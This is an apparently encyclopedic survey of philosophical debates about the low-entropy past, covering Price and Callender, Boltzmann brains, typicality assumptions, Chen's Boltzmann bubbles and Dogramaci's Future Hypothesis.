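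He avoids the double standard by refusing to explain either the universe's first state or its last. He allows that physicists could calculate the first state from a later one, just as they could calculate the last from an earlier one. But such a calculation would not satisfy Price, who wants to know why such an improbable first state occurred.

Callender doubts that anything could explain the low-entropy past. Since entropy tends to rise, the most natural source of a low-entropy state is an earlier state with even lower entropy, which is even less probable. He compares this to the argument that the universe must have been caused by God, to which David Hume responded by asking what caused God. If the chain of explanations has to stop somewhere, Callender thinks it may as well stop at the low-entropy state we already have reason to believe in. Callender also borrows Hume's point that nobody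 can observe regularities in how universes begin, because the universe happens only once.

Callender also denies that an event needs an explanation just because it is improbable. On Christmas Eve 1994, twins named Lorraine and Levinia Christmas were driving to deliver presents to each other when they collided head-on near Flitcham, England. Few people would look for an explanation beyond coincidence.

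Callender borrows another example from the philosopher Hugh Mellor. If fifty marksmen fire at you and all miss, you want to know why, because their skill and intentions made your death very probable. But suppose the universe began five minutes ago with the bullets already flying past you. No mechanism gave their paths any probability, so in Mellor's view you have no reason to be baffled. Callender regards the low-entropy past as a case of the second kind.

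Callender would even call the Past Hypothesis a law of nature. According to the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Lewis, the laws are the axioms of the true theory that best balances simplicity and information. The Past Hypothesis is easy to state and helps to account for all of thermodynamics, so it probably qualifies. If it is a law, entropy in the early universe was low because it was physically impossible for it not to be. This doesn't settle whether the low-entropy past needs an explanation, because physicists sometimes explain one law by another, as Callender concedes.

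Callender objects that new dynamics that made the low-entropy past probable would undermine Boltzmann's account, which needs an improbable beginning. He thinks such a theory would remove the puzzling state instead of explaining it. But a new theory could make a smooth beginning likely and still leave the Boltzmann measure to weight the microstates within it. Most people would call that an explanation of the smoothness. Callender considers Penrose's law just the Past Hypothesis "dressed in fancy clothing" if the Weyl curvature does track entropy.

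Callender's remarks about probability suggest a stronger argument than the one he gives. He takes a measure seriously only if it is well defined, natural and useful in science, and he says the Boltzmann measure qualifies because it supports the whole of thermodynamics. But physicists assume a low-entropy past in all the successful predictions they make with it. Those predictions test how the measure weights the microstates within a macrostate, not how likely the universe was to begin in one macrostate instead of another. Penrose's number concerns the likelihood of the initial macrostate. Callender could therefore have denied that the beginning was improbable in any sense that matters, but he accepts that it was. Price could reply that physicists trust the same measure when they predict that a collapsing cloud of matter will not smooth itself out, and that the big bang in reverse is such a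 collapse.

### How far Price and Callender disagree

Shenker and Baras argue that Price and Callender are mostly talking past each other, because "calls for explanation" has several meanings. It can mean that we have no explanation yet, or that one is possible and worth looking for. Price makes both claims, and Shenker and Baras think that Callender can accept them. It can also mean that we should distrust any theory that leaves the fact unexplained. For example, if a coin alternates between heads and tails over a long series of tosses, we should stop believing that the tosses are independent. Callender denies that the low-entropy past calls for explanation in this last sense, as he confirmed to Shenker and Baras. They find no passage where Price says that it does.

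The dispute is larger than this suggests. In 2004 Price wrote that the smoothness of the early universe suggests that existing theories of gravitating matter have "something very important missing", which comes close to saying that we should distrust theories that leave the smoothness unexplained. Callender not only defends such theories but also describes the wish for an explanation as an itch "that does not need to be scratched", at least when it leads people to posit other worlds, and he doubts that it is a good guide for research.

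Callender also disagrees with Shenker and Baras about whether anyone could discover the explanation, if there is one. Callender relies on Hume's point that we have only one universe to observe. Shenker and Baras answer that scientists do more than generalise from repeated cases. Scientists believe in subatomic particles, which nobody can see, because the particles best explain what people observe, and a theory of the big bang could be justified in the same way. Shenker and Baras concede that the prospects for this may be dim.

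Shenker and Baras agree with Callender that improbability alone is no reason to reject a theory. Every long series of coin tosses is equally improbable, including the ones that look random. A series that alternates heads and tails is suspicious partly because another hypothesis, that somebody controls the coin, would make it likely. Whether the low-entropy past should make physicists distrust their theories may likewise depend on whether they can find a credible alternative that makes it likely. Callender is willing to compare theories once such an alternative exists, while Price takes the smoothness of the early universe as a reason to look for one.

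## How is Price's argument related to Boltzmann brains and anthropic reasoning?

Many cosmologists already distrust any theory on which most observers are chance fluctuations. The usual example is the Boltzmann brain, which the physicists Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo named in 2004. Carroll defines it as matter that is as close to equilibrium as possible while still counting as an intelligent observer. It might be a single brain in otherwise empty space.

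Even a universe that began with low entropy may last long enough to produce such brains. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of space is accelerating. If this continues forever, space will become almost empty, but quantum theory implies that it will keep a tiny, fixed temperature, much like a gas at equilibrium. Carroll estimates that a brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, and that assembling them from the thin radiation in such a space would lower entropy by about 10^66 k.

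He then considers a space the size of the universe we can observe. If it lasted 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of our universe, it would almost certainly contain no Boltzmann brains. If it lasted e^(10^122) seconds, it would contain about e^(10^122) of them and at most 10^124 ordinary observers. (The chance of each brain, e^(−10^66), is far too large to make a visible difference to a number of that size.)

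### What each argument takes as given

Carroll had discussed these brains in 2006 in *Boltzmann's Anthropic Brain*, an essay on his site Preposterous Universe that starts from Price's work on time. It gives two arguments against the fluctuation hypothesis. In one, we assume only that an observer exists. By Eddington's reasoning, the hypothesis then implies that nearly every observer is a lone brain, but we see about a hundred billion galaxies, far more than an observer requires.

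In his other argument, Carroll sets Boltzmann brains aside and takes as given everything we now observe. He concludes, as Price does, that a fluctuation containing our present surroundings almost certainly has a disordered past, though he does not credit the argument to Price.

Anyone can check the Boltzmann brain argument's prediction by looking around, because a lone brain should not find itself among galaxies. Observation can't provide a similar check on Price's argument, because the fluctuations he compares all look alike now. The two arguments also depend on different assumptions about which observers we might have been.

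### Do we have to be typical?

In a vast enough universe, some people will see galaxies even if nearly all observers are lone brains. To count our seeing galaxies as evidence against such a universe, we need a typicality assumption, that each of us should reason as if we were a random member of some class of observers. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the self-sampling assumption and applies it to thermodynamics.

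Bostrom begins with simpler selection effects, including one from Eddington. If a net cannot hold fish of six inches or less, a catch of only longer fish is no evidence against smaller fish in the pond. In anthropic selection, our existence limits what we can observe in the same way. Self-sampling also assigns probabilities to what we should see. If only one observer in a million sees galaxies, our chance of seeing them is one in a million. These probabilities depend on which observers belong to the reference class, which Bostrom treats as a separate problem.

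The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, in *Are We Typical?* (2007), reject the typicality assumption. In Carroll's version of their example, biologists find a 50 per cent chance that Jupiter's atmosphere contains a trillion intelligent beings, and otherwise it contains none. If these Jovians exist, they outnumber the earth's 6.6 billion people (the 2007 figure) by about 150 to 1. On that assumption, the fact that we are human lowers the probability that Jovians exist from 50 to about 0.65 per cent, before anyone has looked at Jupiter.

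Hartle and Srednicki call this the selection fallacy because it treats us as if some process had picked us at random from all the intelligent beings in the solar system, and there was no such process. They add that if noticing you are human were a random draw, two authors who both noticed it would have twice as much evidence against the Jovians, which is absurd. They conclude that only observers with exactly our data matter, and they hold that the number of such observers is irrelevant as long as a theory makes at least one certain to exist.

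This last claim has awkward consequences in a large universe. In a model like one that Hartle and Srednicki use, the universe goes through 1,000 cycles, each of which almost certainly contains observers. Under one theory every cycle is red, and under another ten cycles are red and the rest are blue. If we see red, someone who assumes we are typical observers favours the all-red theory by 100 to 1. Hartle and Srednicki think we have learned nothing about which theory is true, because both make it practically certain that somebody sees red.

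*Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) objects that this rule would end experimental science, since no observation could rule out either of two such theories. According to *Typicality Defended* (2007), a theory's probabilities for all possible observations should add up to one. In the example, the ten-red theory gives a probability of one that somebody sees red and a probability of one that somebody sees blue, which add up to two.

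In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), Srednicki and Hartle accept that predictions in a very large universe require an assumption about which of the many copies of our data is ours. They call the assumed probabilities a xerographic distribution, which may, but need not, treat all observers as equally likely.

### How much typicality Price needs

Most of this criticism doesn't affect Price's argument, which involves neither Jovians nor lone brains because it considers only fluctuations that contain our present macrostate. Carroll recommends a similar restriction, taken from a proposal by Neal, under which we use all our data and treat ourselves as random only among observers who share it. We can't use this rule to infer anything about life on Jupiter. In a fluctuating universe, however, nearly all the observers who share our data have false records.

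A xerographic distribution that gave weight only to observers with a real past would block the argument. Carroll thinks that would be cheating, because it would favour some observers over others based on facts none of them can find out.

Price's argument can also be made without counting copies. If a single region has an endless history, nearly all of it at equilibrium, and is now in our macrostate, the Boltzmann measure gives almost all the weight to microstates with a higher-entropy past, however many similar regions exist elsewhere. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, argue that evidence for vast numbers of Boltzmann brains exactly like you does not confirm that you are one. Their argument, if correct, does not affect the calculation for a single region.

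Carroll had answered Hartle and Srednicki differently in *What if Time Really Exists?* (2008). He argued that, whatever one observer sees and remembers, everything else in a fluctuating universe is almost certainly at equilibrium. Every new experiment should therefore reveal disorder, but none does. This version of Feynman's argument does not assume that we are typical observers.

By 2017 Carroll no longer thought that observation could settle the question. He imagines a scientist who checks that the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, is still there, and concludes that the world is not a fluctuation. But in a fluctuating universe, almost everyone who remembers making this check is a fluctuation with a false memory of it. Whether Carroll's earlier or later answer is right depends on whether we can trust our memories from one moment to the next. If we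 can, each successful check is very strong evidence against the fluctuation hypothesis, but if our only evidence is the present state of our brains and instruments, no check is evidence against it.

### Is the fluctuation hypothesis anthropic?

In 2001 Ćirković argued that a hypothesis that makes our evidence illusory is not properly anthropic. He relies on the weak anthropic principle, which the physicist Brandon Carter stated in 1974: our location in the universe must be compatible with our existence as observers. Ćirković takes this to concern what the universe is really like. If life requires space to be nearly flat, for example, then space must actually be nearly flat, not just look that way. Since the fluctuation hypothesis makes most of our cosmological evidence illusory, he thinks Feynman's ridicule of it does not count against the anthropic principle.

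This dispute is partly about the word "anthropic". Ćirković grants that someone could defend a version of the anthropic principle that covers only observations, and Boltzmann's idea that life exists only in the dips in entropy fits Carter's statement of the principle well. But Ćirković has identified a real difference from ordinary anthropic reasoning, which starts from facts we think we know about life and the cosmos.

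### Theories that undermine their own evidence

A sceptic could keep the fluctuation hypothesis and accept that our records are false. In his 2017 paper, Carroll objects that the false records would include our evidence for the hypothesis. Following Albert, he calls such a theory "cognitively unstable", meaning that it might be true but nobody could be justified in believing it.

Carroll therefore adds a premise about prior probabilities, our degrees of belief before considering the evidence. He thinks a theory that would destroy our reasons for believing it should have a prior probability of zero, or very close to it. Carroll admits that this premise doesn't show that the theory is false. The premise also applies to any model in which the universe begins with low entropy but lasts long enough for fluctuations to dominate, and he wants cosmologists to change such models. This may not be difficult,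 because Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space can settle into a quantum state in which no real fluctuations happen. Their conclusion depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics.

Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, go further and claim that the reasoning is self-contradictory. The standard argument starts from the laws of physics and our present data, and concludes that we are probably fluctuations. But nobody can infer laws from the state of the world at a single moment, because laws connect different times. We know them only through records of past experiments. If those records are reliable, entropy was lower in the past and we are not fluctuations. Otherwise, we have no reason to believe the laws that the argument assumes. Rovelli and Wolpert therefore reject the premise that we may keep the laws while discarding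 the records that support them.

None of this is an objection to Price, who uses the argument to discredit the fluctuation hypothesis and never concludes that our records are false. But a gap remains, because Rovelli and Wolpert concede that a fluctuation whose entropy was lowest exactly 500 years ago involves no contradiction. Entropy would have risen ever since, and records made since then would be reliable. They dismiss this variant because no data could confirm or refute it, and say that cosmological data support a low-entropy state 13 billion years ago instead. But telescopes would show the same things in either case, so the data favour the older date only if we already trust evidence of what happened more than 500 years ago.

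### Boltzmann bubbles

Chen argues that even the Past Hypothesis needs an extra assumption to escape Price's problem. If the universe lasts long enough after it reaches equilibrium, fluctuations will reproduce our present macrostate many times, and nearly all these copies will have false records. Anyone who accepts the Past Hypothesis must therefore also assume that we live between the universe's low-entropy beginning and its first equilibrium. Chen calls this a postulate about self-locating probability, meaning the probability of being at one place or time instead of another.

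A defender of the fluctuation hypothesis can then add such a postulate too. In an earlier version of the paper, *Time's Arrow and De Se Probabilities* (2020), Chen supposes that we live in a "Boltzmann bubble", a fluctuation large enough to contain our present surroundings, with the usual correlations between things. (Without those correlations, it might contain Napoleon's left shoe but not his right.) Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, compares the two theories as follows:

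P(F|E) / P(M|E) = P(F) / P(M) × P(E|F) / P(E|M).

Here F is the bubble theory, M is the Past Hypothesis with its added postulate, and E is our evidence. Chen constructed the bubble theory so that both theories make the evidence equally probable, which makes the last ratio 1. He also judges them about equally simple, so P(F) and P(M) are roughly equal. If these are the only two candidates, we should think there is about a 50% chance that most of our beliefs about the past are false.

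The judgement about simplicity is open to doubt because Chen defines the bubble's correlations as those that would have evolved from the low-entropy beginning, so part of the bubble theory's content comes from its rival. He replies that a theory is no more complex just because its definition mentions another theory.

Chen also denies that every fluctuation theory has to undermine itself. If a bubble's entropy was lowest 500 years ago, the experiments behind modern physics really took place, and only earlier history is false. He sees no good reason to prefer a longer bubble, because longer ones are much rarer. The earth alone, by absorbing sunlight and giving it off as heat, produces about 10^45 k of entropy a year. Each extra year of real history therefore makes a bubble less probable by a factor of at least exp(10^45).

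This answers Carroll's charge of instability and resolves the contradiction that Rovelli and Wolpert found, but it requires an arbitrary boundary. People alive at the start of such a bubble would have detailed memories of childhoods that never happened, while their grandchildren's memories would be accurate. We have to accept this only if the Boltzmann measure is the right guide to what to believe about the past.

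### Does the Past Hypothesis need a defence of its own?

In Boltzmann's universe, the measure has a physical meaning because it gives the share of an endless history that a region spends in each macrostate. If the universe began 14 billion years ago, there is no endless past, so the measure can't have this meaning. A sceptic who uses it against the Past Hypothesis must also assume that it is rational to spread initial beliefs evenly over all possible microstates.

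Meacham, in *The Meta-Reversibility Objection*, argues that if statistical probabilities express what a rational person should believe before having any evidence, the same even-handedness should apply to possible laws about how the universe began. A law requiring a high-entropy beginning is then much more probable than the Past Hypothesis, and scepticism about the past returns. Meacham avoids this by rejecting that assumption about probabilities and treating them as chances that belong to the laws of nature. On this view, the chances within a theory don't determine how probable the theory itself is.

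The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci replies that this still doesn't explain why it is rational to believe the Past Hypothesis. His draft paper, *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, argues that there is no principled explanation if the laws are symmetric in time. He lets us assume that we have hands and did not appear seconds ago, which rules out our being lone brains. But if we treat all microstates as equally likely, the Past Hypothesis is still very improbable. Its defenders must give it a higher prior probability, and the best reason Dogramaci can find for doing so is its simplicity.

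He then introduces the Future Hypothesis, according to which entropy will be as low 14 billion years from now as it was 14 billion years ago. It is exactly as simple as the Past Hypothesis, so he argues that if simplicity justifies belief in one, it justifies belief in the other, and we should expect entropy to start falling now. Omelettes would turn back into eggs and adults would shrink into children. This resembles the Gold universe that Price takes seriously, except that the turning point of a Gold universe is usually in the remote future.

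One might object that we have watched ice melt, which the Past Hypothesis predicts better than the Future Hypothesis does. Dogramaci concedes this but replies that both hypotheses could be true. The alternative to the Future Hypothesis is its denial, and once we accept the Past Hypothesis, the Future Hypothesis and its denial fit our observations equally well. If positing low entropy at more times makes the Past Hypothesis better than Chen's bubble, it should also make the Future Hypothesis better than its denial.

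Dogramaci considers three responses. We could allow people to start with any consistent set of beliefs, but then belief in a flat earth would be as reasonable as any other. We could extrapolate from melting ice and spreading smoke to the whole history of the universe, which he considers a flimsy basis for cosmology. The option he finds least bad is to give up the premise that the laws are symmetric in time, perhaps in favour of a theory like GRW, though he is uncomfortable with using philosophy to dictate an answer to physicists.

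Defenders of the Past Hypothesis could instead dispute his use of simplicity. A theory may be simple because it has few special conditions, no matter how many moments it assigns low entropy to. On this view, one low-entropy condition and the Boltzmann measure are enough to account for what we observe, and a second condition at the other end of time adds complexity without explaining anything more. The melting ice is then a reason to put the single condition in the past. This reply relies on our memories of ice melting, which Dogramaci allows, but defenders would still have to show that the Past Hypothesis is simpler than a Boltzmann bubble.
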